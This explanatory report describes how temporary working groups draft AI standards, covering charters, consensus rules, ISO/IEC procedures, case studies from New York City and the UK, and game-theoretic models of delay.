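# Temporary Working Groups That Draft AI Standards

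## What a temporary working group is and what it hands over

A technical standard is a written specification for repeated use, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the method for testing a crash helmet. Some of the first usable text for AI standards comes from temporary working groups, in which experts meet for a limited time, write a draft and pass it to an organisation that can adopt it.

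Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a technical specification is a standard only if a recognised standardisation body has adopted it for repeated or continuous application and compliance is voluntary. The US definition, in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), covers terminology, test methods, performance requirements and management practices, but excludes rules of professional conduct and institutional codes of ethics.

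The international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. The European ones are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. When the European Commission requests a standard from one of these three, only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to adopt it. The people who wrote the text can't vote on it as experts, and the Commission can't vote either. US federal agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of government-written ones, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. To qualify, a body must have an open and balanced process, provide due process and appeals, and decide by consensus.

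Compliance with a standard is voluntary, but a standard can have significant legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support EU law. According to the Commission, once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to conform with the law, and an authority that doubts this has to prove that it does not.

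These standards have been slow to arrive for AI. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission expected the first harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act only in 2026, and it would then still have to review them. Meanwhile, it has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models that helps providers comply but does not bring the presumption of conformity. Developers have to make decisions before standards exist. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, points out that developers already use tests of biological capability when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards or restrict access, although evaluators test and report in different ways.

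### The four marks of a temporary working group

A temporary working group has a stated task, a stated product, an expected end, and no power to adopt its own draft. The task limits what the group works on, and the product is text that another body can use directly. The group is expected to close unless somebody makes a case for continuing. Its draft becomes a standard only if another body adopts it.

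Working groups inside ISO and IEC have all four marks. Under the joint procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), a committee sets up a working group for specific projects, and the group reports to the committee. Six months after the last project ends, the central office disbands the group unless the committee's secretary justifies keeping it. These rules took effect on 5 October 2026. Every project must now be assigned to a working group, a requirement that ISO (2026) describes as a significant shift.

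Other temporary groups work outside any standards body, and their text has a weaker status. Under Regulation 1025/2012, a document is a "draft standard" only once it is being considered for adoption and circulated for public comment. Anything earlier is preparatory work, including what the US standards agency NIST calls a "zero draft".

Standing committees and advisory panels both resemble temporary working groups. A standing committee differs mainly in how long it lasts. JTC 21 has a programme of AI standards to write, and an ISO or IEC committee remains responsible for its documents after publication, when it must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw each one. An advisory panel may be as short-lived as a working group, but it delivers recommendations. ISO/IEC allows a committee's advisory group to make proposals about drafting a publication, but not to prepare the publication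 itself.

In a public consultation, outsiders comment and the authority that convened it writes the final text. The Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-119 this way. It asked for information in March 2012, held a workshop that May and received about 70 comments. It published a proposed revision in February 2014 and received more than 80 further comments. It then issued the final text, effective in January 2016, with replies to the more substantive points.

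A working group's rules have an effect only if other people follow them, whereas a research collaboration is finished when it publishes its findings. For example, researchers might run a controlled trial of whether an AI system helps novices with laboratory work. A working group on the same subject would write rules for running and reporting such trials.

### Consensus

US and European rules both favour standards developed by consensus. Circular A-119 defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", and requires fair, impartial, open and transparent consideration of comments and objections. Regulation 1025/2012 is more exact about which opposition prevents consensus. Under its definition, there is no consensus while an important group among those affected keeps up sustained opposition on a substantial issue. The process must also try to take account of every party's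 views and reconcile conflicting arguments. The regulation applies this definition to specifications from outside the official standards bodies, but the wording matches ISO and IEC's own definition.

In ISO/IEC, the committee's leadership judges which opposition is sustained, which issues are substantial and which interests are important. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if an important part of the interests concerned has maintained it in minuted meetings and it is incompatible with the committee's consensus. The leaders must then try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they may record the objection and carry on, and the objectors may appeal.

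*Consensus in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2024) compares two internet bodies that seek different levels of agreement. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, the chair of a group looks for "rough consensus". Agreement of 51 per cent is too little, 99 per cent is more than enough, and the chair decides about everything between. The World Wide Web Consortium looks for the absence of any sustained objection, so in theory one person can delay a declaration of consensus, though the chair may record the dissent and move on.

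Nottingham warns that pushing too hard for perfect agreement lets whoever is willing to hold out longest make the decision. Silence can also mislead, because a chair cannot easily tell whether quiet members agree or aren't paying attention. He also recalls that the group standardising HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, lacked the information to settle a few questions on their merits, so its members reached consensus on tossing a coin.

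### From working draft to published standard

Procedures differ between standards bodies, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* divides them all into the same six broad stages. At ISO and IEC, a project begins as a proposal. The committee's participating members (the national bodies with an active role in it) vote on the proposal for 12 weeks by default. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also name experts to do the work. The proposer must make every effort to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline, so text from an outside group can enter the process at this stage.

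After that the text passes through these stages:

| Stage | Text | Who responds, and for how long | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in the working group; no fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Committee members; 8 weeks, at most 16 | Consensus of participating members, in the chair's judgement |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies; 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
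| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies; 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | Central office; up to 6 weeks | Correction of errors and release |

In the preparatory stage, a project leader and the nominated experts write the text. Experts appointed by national bodies act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. Countries have their main chance to comment on technical content in the committee stage. The secretariat compiles the comments, and the committee must respond to every one. Further drafts follow until the chair finds consensus or the committee abandons or defers the project. A chair who is unsure whether there is consensus may rely on a two-thirds vote.

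At the enquiry stage, voting rules replace the chair's judgement, and sustained opposition is no longer a consideration. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments. The working group normally meets again to deal with the comments. A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. One that needs them usually goes to a final vote, after which no more technical changes can be made. If the enquiry draft fails, the committee can revise it for another vote or round of comments, turn it into a Technical Specification (a document for subjects still under development), or cancel the project.

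At their default lengths, the proposal ballot, the committee consultation and the two later votes take a total of 38 weeks, not counting time spent writing or resolving comments. A committee can shorten this by skipping the committee stage when the experts already agree. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months.

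### Three kinds of draft

Temporary groups in AI produce threat models, evaluation criteria and institutional designs. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which path, against what, and under which assumptions. For biological misuse, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) names three elements that a threat model must specify: the actor, the environment in which the AI system is deployed, and the pathway to harm. For example, a threat model might describe a person with little laboratory training who uses a public chatbot to get past failures that would otherwise stop the attempt.

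An evaluation criterion specifies what evaluators test, how they test it and which results count as failures. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has one for chatbots. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the kinds of user who might write hazardous prompts, classifies those prompts, and gives guidelines for marking each response as "violating" or "non-violating". The tester feeds the prompts to a system and records the responses, then specialised evaluator models apply the guidelines.

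An institutional design is a proposal for which body does what, with which powers, members, money and oversight. NTI's *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals White Paper* (2024) compares existing organisations that a new forum on AI and biosecurity could be modelled on. The World Economic Forum, for instance, promotes cooperation between the public and private sectors but neither sets standards nor develops tools. NTI recommends that the new forum at first operate as an independent international body, much like the World Economic Forum and IBBIS (a biosecurity organisation), and focus on practical tools in the short term.

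These drafts depend on one another. For example, a group needs a threat model to decide what a biology test should measure. Without one, a system that scores well on factual questions might seem dangerous, but NTI notes that such a score is weak evidence of added risk if the actor still lacks materials, hands-on skill or laboratory capacity. Evidence that the system can troubleshoot failed experiments is stronger, provided that this help would let the actor complete a step they otherwise couldn't.

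The criteria then have to specify how evaluators should run the test. NTI notes, for example, that an evaluator who sets a model's reasoning effort to "high" rather than "max" can get a different score from the same model, and published results do not always report the setting. A low score helps rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators drew out the system's full performance.

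Even when a result is sound, someone must still decide who acts on it. In Circular A-119, "conformity assessment" means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It includes a supplier's own declaration, testing, inspection and certification. An institutional design specifies which of these arrangements to use and who may respond to a failure. Two organisations can also interpret a finding the same way but make different decisions because their thresholds differ. NTI plans an exercise in which participants will apply one finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release, then trace their disagreements to the evidence, the threat model or the decision rule.

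The drafters of criteria also need some idea of who will apply them. An institution that can only query the public version of a model cannot use a criterion that requires access to the model's internal workings.

### Borderline cases

An IETF working group writes a charter with dated work items and expects to last two or three years, but the work often takes longer. In December 1995 the IETF took on a standard for cookies, the small pieces of data a website uses to recognise a returning browser. It published one in February 1997, which immediately met technical and political objections. It published the replacement only in October 2000, after about two years in which the text hardly changed. Such a group still fits the definition because its members expect to finish, a senior committee must approve the text, and the same committee must approve a new charter before the group can take on new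 work.

The AI Risk and Reliability group at MLCommons is closer to a standing committee that works in short cycles than to a temporary working group. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* lists a weekly meeting and four continuing tasks, including curating tests and defining benchmarks, but no closing date. When version 1.0 of the group's benchmark was released in December 2024, insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that the group planned further updates as the technology advanced. Version 1.1 followed in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons also publishes the benchmark itself and doesn't need an outside body to adopt it.

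NTI's evaluation group, which it convenes with the organisation Concordia AI, has a stated task and a list of first products, including a taxonomy of evaluations and a reporting template. It will not certify evaluations or make release decisions for its participants. But NTI calls it "a standing channel for technical exchange" and sets no end date, so it is a standing forum, although its first products are working-group drafts. For those drafts, the missing end date may matter less than the fact that NTI has named no body to adopt them or keep them up to date. NTI intends to publish them for developers, governments and outside evaluators.

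## Charter, roles and rules of work

A charter fixes a group's task, limits, products, roles, rules and dates. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998), also known as RFC 2418, describes it as a contract between the group and the IETF. A prospective chair negotiates the text with an area director, a senior participant who oversees one field of the IETF's work. The IETF then announces the proposal publicly for at least a week and notifies other standards organisations. After that, the area directors approve or reject the charter together as a steering group.

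People unsure whether a subject needs a group can first hold an exploratory session, nicknamed a "birds of a feather" meeting. They can hold at most two on the same topic, so these sessions can't replace the group.

The IETF is revising these rules. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026) would replace the 1998 document, which stays in force unless the IETF approves the new one. In slides from March 2026, Salz and colleagues say the goal is to make the foundational documents "match reality".

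### What each part of a charter prevents

The scope states which problem the group will work on and keeps the work from spreading to others. Under RFC 2418, a chair may reject or defer a contribution that falls outside the charter, concerns a topic the group hasn't opened yet, repeats something the group has already resolved, or is too minor to affect a settled decision. The charter of the group now revising RFC 2418, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, allows only "narrow updates" to the IETF's governance documents.

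A charter's exclusions list related subjects that a reader might reasonably assume are in scope, which prevents late arguments about what the convener meant. RFC 2418 has no separate heading for exclusions, but it tells area directors to check for overlap with other groups and other standards bodies before they approve a charter.

Naming a group's products in its charter prevents the group from meeting for months with nothing to hand over. Bradner accepts "Internet-Draft finished" as a milestone but rejects "discuss via email", because nobody can check whether a discussion is complete.

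The intended recipient is the body that can adopt the draft. An IETF group has one from the start because the steering group reviews its documents, but a group outside any standards body has to find one or risk writing a text that nobody will publish or maintain. Some of Bradner's tests for a new IETF group help here. Area directors consider whether future users want the work, and whether the IETF can influence a technology that another body or industry consortium is already developing. They also consider whether the plan is an open effort or an attempt to "bless" technology from elsewhere, which would leave IETF participants with little influence. A temporary group that brings a finished text to a standards body should expect the same suspicion.

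With milestones, a group can notice delays while it can still act on them, and outsiders can see when to contribute. RFC 2418 suggests spacing milestones three to six months apart, which suits a group that lasts for years. A group with 16 weeks needs one every two or three weeks.

A decision rule sets out in advance who determines whether the group has agreed, and how. Without one, members who are losing an argument about the text can dispute the procedure instead.

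The closing condition prevents a group from continuing after its task is done. An IETF group normally disbands when its work is finished, although one that has produced a standard often goes dormant and keeps its mailing list open for reviews. RFC 2418 also lets the area director rewrite the charter, replace the chair or close the group if it evidently can't finish or its original assumptions no longer hold, though the group can appeal the decision.

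### Chair, editor, secretariat and members

The chair runs the process, which at the IETF includes publishing agendas, judging consensus, finding people to do the work and making sure the group meets its milestones. A chair can refuse to let unprepared or disruptive people speak. Bradner expects a few dedicated participants to do most of the work, and makes the chair responsible for recruiting enough experts to share it fairly.

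The editor writes the group's decisions into the text and has a good deal of influence, since a small change of wording can reopen a question or settle one that the group left open. The IETF therefore usually appoints different people as chair and editor. A secretary may take the minutes and record decisions, and a divided group can appoint a facilitator, who manages the discussion without contributing to its technical content.

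The IETF's central secretariat provides administrative support, such as archives and announcements. In a temporary group outside a standards body, the secretariat may also collect comments, handle confidential material and interview members, and it can shape the draft by deciding which comments to summarise and how. The charter should specify whether secretariat staff may propose text.

Members at the IETF take part as individuals, and anyone can join. A smaller "design team", the IETF's version of a drafting core, can meet privately and restrict its membership while it works on a hard problem. The full group can approve, change or reject whatever the team produces. If a meeting reaches a decision on something the mailing list hasn't discussed, the list must review it, so people who can't afford to travel still have a say.

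These roles don't guarantee a good draft. Bradner warns that competent newcomers can reach "good working group consensus about a bad design" because they don't know the history of the internet's architecture. To guard against this, an area director may assign a senior participant as a consultant, and may withhold approval of a new group if no suitable consultant is available. A group writing tests for AI systems could likewise bring in, for example, a measurement specialist.

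### When an objection has been answered

RFC 2418 leaves rough consensus to the chair's judgement, with percentages as a loose guide. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) argues that no percentage can settle the matter and that the chair has to look at whether the group has dealt with each objection. RFC 7282 is informational and doesn't overrule RFC 2418.

The chair's first job is to distinguish dislike of a proposal from a real problem with it. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, people who prefer format B will object, and if the chair asks about B, those who prefer A will object. Resnick recommends asking whether anyone can't live with A, and why. The group can then examine the reasons, and often it changes the proposal or the objector accepts that the choice is merely unappealing.

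In one of Resnick's examples, a participant complains that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y would be simpler to program. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of code similar to X and think that an untested design might stop different products from working together. The chair can declare rough consensus for X even if the participant still disagrees, after checking that the group understood the complaint, considered the consequences of leaving the problem unfixed, and chose a solution that meets the technical requirements. The chair must also explain the decision to the participant, who can appeal.

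Two further examples show why Resnick distrusts counting:

- A hundred people support a protocol, and a few warn that it will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. Nobody answers them. There is no consensus, however many people say that the document is ready.
- Five active experts answer an objection from a sixth, who then recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it. The chair asks the newcomers whether they have any new information, and none replies. The chair can still declare rough consensus.

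Resnick admits that the second decision would be extremely hard to make, and hard to review on appeal. He also warns chairs against agreement that leaves objections unresolved. An objector may give up from exhaustion without getting an answer. If two members each drop their objection to the other's proposal, the document ends up with two unresolved problems.

Nottingham and Resnick (2026), in *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups*, turn these ideas into more precise rules. Theirs is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. It distinguishes "accommodating" an objection, which means changing the proposal to satisfy it, from "addressing" it, which can happen in three ways:

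1. The group accommodates the objection.
2. The objector withdraws it or stops pressing it.
3. The chair finds either that it has no bearing on the merits of the decision, or that it identifies a genuine problem but the alternatives are worse.

A chair who makes one of the findings in the third case after a full discussion must explain why. If the finding is that the alternatives are worse, the chair must also say which ones the group compared, and these always include leaving out the disputed element and postponing the decision. Chairs should not judge consensus on documents they wrote. Once the group has recorded a decision, only new information can reopen it, and the arrival of a new participant doesn't count as new information.

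Suppose a group is drafting a chatbot test with 500 prompts, and one member objects that this is too few to detect rare failures. The others agree, but small testing organisations can't afford the 5,000 prompts the member wants. The group keeps 500 and requires testers to report the margin of error, but the member still objects. The chair could find the objection outweighed, provided the group had seriously compared requiring 500 prompts, requiring 5,000 and setting no minimum. The adopting body would then learn from the explanation of that finding that the test is weak at detecting rare failures.

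Nottingham and Resnick believe that ISO and IEC would find no consensus when an objection is both well founded and maintained. In practice, ISO and IEC may be less strict. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) quotes their rule that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

Both systems depend heavily on the person in charge. Flater, who works at NIST, suggests measuring agreement by voting when cooperation breaks down. His simplest model uses the share of votes in favour:

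p = votes in favour ÷ (votes in favour + votes against)

The group also sets a threshold, T, and a minimum number of votes, Q. If at least Q people vote, there is consensus for the proposal when p is at least T, and consensus against it when p is at most 1 − T. A value in between shows a lack of consensus. With fewer than Q votes, the result is no evidence either way. For example, a group of 15 might set T at two-thirds and Q at 10. A vote of 8 to 4 would then pass, 7 to 5 would show a lack of consensus, and 6 to 3 would be no evidence either way because only 9 people voted.

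The IETF has a good reason to avoid voting, since it has no fixed membership and anyone could recruit extra voters. That reason is much weaker for a temporary group with a closed list of members. Such a group can let the chair judge consensus and use a vote as a fallback.

### Group size and structured judgement

Bradner estimates from experience that an IETF group needs at least four or five active people in management roles, plus one or two dozen who attend meetings and contribute by email. The number of members can also be a poor measure of how many people are working. Flater describes a case study by Andersson and colleagues of a Swedish committee that helped write ISO standards on information security. Most participants were silent and passive, while a fairly small group of active members developed the standards and decided for themselves when opposition was too strong to ignore.

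Research on other kinds of work favours small teams. In *Group Size, Group Development, and Group Productivity*, Wheelan (2009) studied 329 work groups and found that those with three to eight members were significantly more productive than those with nine or more. She compared existing groups, so differences in their tasks or organisations might explain part of the result. Still, it supports having a handful of people write the draft and a larger group review it.

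Researchers have also compared open discussion with structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer questions separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the method's accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. They were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.

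Graefe and Armstrong (2011) found a smaller advantage in a later experiment, *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*. They gave 227 people ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi did better than face-to-face meetings on two questions and about equally well on the other eight, but participants preferred talking in person.

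These experiments tested estimates that researchers could check against a correct answer. A working group faces some questions like that, such as how often a test will wrongly fail a safe system, and having members write separate estimates is a way to begin on them that takes little effort. The experiments provide much less evidence about how to choose an acceptable level of risk or agree on a definition, and members have to hear each other's reasons to make those decisions.

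### Rules for groups of competitors

AI working groups often bring together companies that sell rival products and may hold useful evidence they don't want to share. The IETF usually handles this by having its groups work in public, keep public archives and publish minutes that list attendees. This openness makes secret deals harder, but it would also discourage a company from describing a failure in an unreleased model.

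Many private meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule doesn't keep the information itself confidential, so a group that needs confidential test results must add other protections. For example, the secretariat can remove company names and combine the results before members see them. The group should agree on these protections before the work starts, because each company's lawyers will want to review them.

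A company could help write a standard that requires its own patented method, then charge everyone who follows it. Under RFC 2418, area directors should consider known intellectual property rights before they approve a group. ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union share a patent policy under which the holder of a patent that a standard requires can offer licences for free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse to license it. If the holder refuses, the standard can't include anything that depends on the patent. A temporary group should ask for patent disclosures early, while it can still choose another method.

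Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and following a standards body's procedures is not a complete defence. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a proposal for a widely used electrical code to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association responsible for the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that they had circumvented its rules without breaking them, but the court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, was not immune from antitrust liability. Resnick's story of the hundred recruited colleagues is close to these real events.

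Chatbot subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

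A working group can reduce its antitrust risk by keeping to technical questions. Its members can agree on how to test a model and report the result. They should not discuss prices, customers or release dates, and each company should decide for itself what to do after a bad result. That last restriction hinders safety work, because some members may want a shared commitment to delay a dangerous model. They would need a regulator or legislature to impose it, or legal advice that a particular agreement is lawful.

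### New York City's task force, 2018–2019

In January 2018, New York City became the first US jurisdiction to create by law a task force on automated decision systems, the software that city agencies use to make or support decisions. The task force was advisory and did not write a standard, but the law served as its charter. The law, reprinted in the task force's final report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019), called for recommendations on six subjects, including how people could get explanations of decisions and how the city could detect discrimination. The report was due to the mayor and the speaker of the city council within 18 months, and the task force would dissolve 60 days after submitting it.

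The law set no interim milestones or decision rule, and it did not require agencies to describe their systems to the task force. The AI Now Institute, which had a member on the task force, published a critical history, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), that traces the last omission to bargaining over the bill. The original bill required agencies to publish their source code, and a later version required a public list of systems. The council then removed all the disclosure requirements and kept only the task force, though no official said that listing the systems was outside the task force's job.

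Members spent the autumn and winter mainly debating what counted as an automated decision system. The law's definition was so broad that it arguably included a spreadsheet that adds numbers. In April 2019, 11 months after the mayor announced the appointments, the chairs told the city council that the members had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any system the city used. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019), given by two members, warned that recommendations based on hypothetical examples would be too abstract to use. *Open Algorithms Law* (Haven and Selbst, 2019) asked the council to make sure that the task force received details of real systems.

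The task force eventually worked out a legal review procedure and examined four systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. It collected more than 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public. Its final report proposed a central structure for managing automated systems and a framework for deciding which ones deserved most attention, but no agreed definition. Members also disagreed about how specific to be and whether the new structure should have enforcement powers, so the report included only what they could all accept. It also said that coordinating 20 volunteers was difficult.

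*Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), by the advocacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, concludes that the task force failed to make meaningful recommendations and offered ideas that didn't require a task force. That is a little harsh, since the mayor created a post for managing algorithms on the day the task force's report came out. But the law called for procedures, and the report mostly left them for a future office to develop.

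The charter should have guaranteed members access to information by stating which systems they would see, by what date and under what confidentiality terms. It could also have let the chairs impose a working definition after a month or two. An access rule would probably have produced a more specific report, since the task force did review four systems once it had a procedure. But such a rule might not have passed, because the council had just given up disclosure to get the bill through. A more modest rule would have helped in either case. If the information hadn't arrived by a fixed date, the chairs would have had to tell the council and ask for a narrower task. The council would then have learned of the problem months before its April hearing.

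### The UK group on copyright and AI

In March 2023, Patrick Vallance, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, recommended a code of practice on copyright and AI in his *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*. The government accepted this, and the Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright policy, brought together a group of AI companies and representatives of copyright owners. The code was meant to help AI developers get licences to use protected works while protecting the owners. The government had hoped for a code by the summer and said legislation might follow if the parties couldn't agree.

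In February 2024, the government announced in its response to its consultation on AI regulation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that the group would not be able to agree an effective voluntary code. Ministers would take over discussions with the two sides.

The group had no firm rule for what would happen if it failed. Both sides knew that legislation might follow but not what it would contain, so each could hope that Parliament or the courts would give it more than a compromise would. A majority vote wouldn't have helped, because a company that lost the vote could decline to follow a voluntary code.

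The group might have saved part of the work by excluding from its scope the question of when training an AI model requires a licence. It could then have written a technical method for owners to signal their wishes, or a standard format for describing training data. Probably no drafting rule could have saved the whole code, because the two sides disagreed about who was entitled to what, and only lawmakers or judges could settle that.

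### A charter for a 16-week group

The invented charter below has the seven parts described above, plus a rule on inputs, which New York lacked. Under its rules, disputed passages go to the recipient as open questions, so one disagreement need not hold up the whole draft.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Write a method for testing whether an AI agent stops working when its operator tells it to. |
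| Exclusions | Physical robots, rankings of named products, and decisions about whether to release a product. |
| Products | A test method of at most 15 pages, one worked example, and a list of open questions and unresolved objections with the chair's replies. |
| Recipient | The national AI standards committee. It has agreed in writing to decide within eight weeks of hand-off whether to propose the text as a first working draft. |
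| Inputs | By week 2, four developers give the secretariat records of agents receiving stop commands, including failures. If fewer than three do so, the convener narrows the task or closes the group. |
| People | Fifteen members, including a chair and two editors. Five members, including both editors but not the chair, write the draft. No employer has more than two members. The secretariat may not propose text. |
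| Milestones | Week 3: definitions, chosen by the chair if members disagree. Week 6: first draft. Weeks 7–8: public comments. Week 11: second draft. Weeks 12–13: final objections. Week 15: decision. Week 16: hand-off. |
| Decision rule | The chair judges rough consensus and answers every maintained objection in writing. If the chair is unsure, members vote: at least ten must vote, and two-thirds of the votes must be in favour. A passage that fails moves to the list of open questions. Members may appeal to the convener within five days. |
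| Information and competition | The secretariat removes company names from test records before members see them. Members disclose any patents they know the method would require. They don't discuss prices, customers or release plans, and a competition lawyer attends every meeting. |
| Closing condition | The group closes at hand-off or at the end of week 16, whichever comes first. The editors answer the recipient's questions for eight more weeks. |

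## What a deadline does to a group that has to agree

Most standards groups take far longer than 16 weeks. The case for holding a group to such a short limit has three premises:

1. Much of the delay in standards work comes from members holding out for their own interests.
2. A deadline cuts that delay.
3. If the group loses some quality by hurrying, somebody can restore it in a later version.

### Delay as a war of attrition

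Suppose two firms sponsor rival formats for reporting the results of AI tests. The formats are equally good, the group can adopt only one, and both firms would rather have either than none. Each firm gains 12 units more if the group picks that firm's format rather than the other one, and loses 1 unit for each month without a standard. The numbers are invented, and the case is much simpler than a real dispute. The firms argue until one gives up, which economists call a war of attrition.

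A firm will hold out for another month only if the chance that its rival gives up in that month, multiplied by the 12 units at stake, covers the 1 unit that waiting costs. If the two firms behave alike, each therefore gives up at a rate of 1 in 12 per month. Since either can end the contest, it ends at a rate of 1 in 6 per month, and the average delay is:

12 ÷ (2 × 1) = 6 months

Halving the stake to 6 units halves the delay to three months. With the full stake, the two firms together lose an average of 12 units by waiting, which is as much as the winner gains by winning.

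Now suppose the convener announces that a coin toss will settle the matter if the firms are still deadlocked on a certain date. The toss gives each firm an even chance of 12 units, which is worth 6. Neither firm will give up in the last six months before the toss.

| Date of the toss | What the firms do | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Accept the result | None |
| Month 3 | Both wait for the toss | 3 months |
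| Month 12 | Either may give up in the first six months. If neither does (a 37 per cent chance), both wait for the toss | 6 months |
| No toss | Either may give up at any time | 6 months |

In this example, a deadline saves time only if it is shorter than the delay the group would have had without one. The firms then use all the time it allows.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a more realistic contest, in which the two proposals differ in quality and each sponsor knows only the quality of its own. If the winning proposal has quality q, its sponsor receives W × q and the loser receives L × q, where W is larger than L. The paper measures vested interest as v = (W − L) ÷ L, so v is 1 when the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

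A sponsor gains more from winning if its proposal is better, but its payoff from giving up doesn't depend on its own proposal's quality. Sponsors of good proposals therefore hold out longer, and the better proposal wins. The delay is proportional to v and disappears when v is zero, because both sponsors then want the better proposal to win.

Here the delay is useful because it separates good proposals from bad ones. But it is not worthwhile when both proposals are good, because the group waits a long time for a small improvement.

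Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral party that can't judge quality can often still do better by letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random. It should wait as long as the average quality of the proposals that could still be in the contest is more than 1 + v times the quality of a proposal whose sponsor would give up at that moment. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and v is 0.5, the neutral party should step in once any proposal below 50 would have dropped out. If v is 1, it should step in earlier, at about 33, because each further month of sorting does more harm.

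The neutral party could be a member with a deciding vote and no stake in the outcome, or a customer big enough to start using one proposal without waiting. It could also be a government agency that will choose by a set date unless the group agrees first. The EU has a similar backup, called "common specifications", for when standards aren't ready. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to clarify how these specifications can be used and to set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.

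A deadline is weaker without a fallback. A convener can threaten to close the group without a standard, but Farrell and Simcoe point out that members who all want some standard can start again. Even a threat to choose a proposal at random may not be believable if the deadline is early. In their model, sponsors of weaker proposals give up in a rush at the deadline, and the neutral party is then tempted to allow more time in the hope of sorting the remaining proposals. Deadlines also slip in practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out about ten weeks after its legal deadline.

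The fallback also has to be neutral. Under the 16-week charter in the previous section, disputed passages become open questions, so a member who wants no rule on a subject can prevent one, at least for a while, by refusing to agree. For the few passages that matter most, a group could choose a default text at the start, before members know who will gain from it.

The model assumes that both sides prefer either proposal to nothing, which was probably untrue of the UK's group on copyright and AI. It also rules out compromise. That is reasonable for two incompatible formats, but a group divided between 500 and 5,000 test prompts can settle on 2,000. Groups can also put both options in the standard, as the negotiators of the V.42 standard for modems did. But then two products can follow the same standard and still not work together, or, with an AI test, two laboratories could get results that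 nobody can compare.

### Why internet standards slowed down

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2008), Tim Simcoe used IETF records to test whether vested interests cause delay. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 per cent in 2001. Simcoe measured this share for each working group with a "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of email domains on the group's mailing list that belonged to companies.

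The more commercial groups might also have had harder technical problems, which could make a simple comparison with less commercial groups misleading. Simcoe therefore used a second set of documents as a control. The IETF publishes informational and experimental documents through the same process as its standards, often from the same working groups, but doesn't endorse them. Slow chairs and busy reviewers delay these documents too, but firms have much less reason to fight over them. Simcoe measured how the gap in delay between standards and these documents changed as a group became more commercial.

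Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 5 to 8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which adds up to about seven months. Simcoe (2010), a revision of the paper that uses 2,601 drafts from 249 groups, has a main estimate of 7.8 days per point, or nearly eight months over the same rise. Simcoe's other estimates ranged from 5.4 days, when he compared documents within the same group, to 12.3 days, when he allowed for contentious drafts moving to the unendorsed route. The published article, Simcoe (2012), likewise links the slowdown to conflicts created by the internet's commercialisation.

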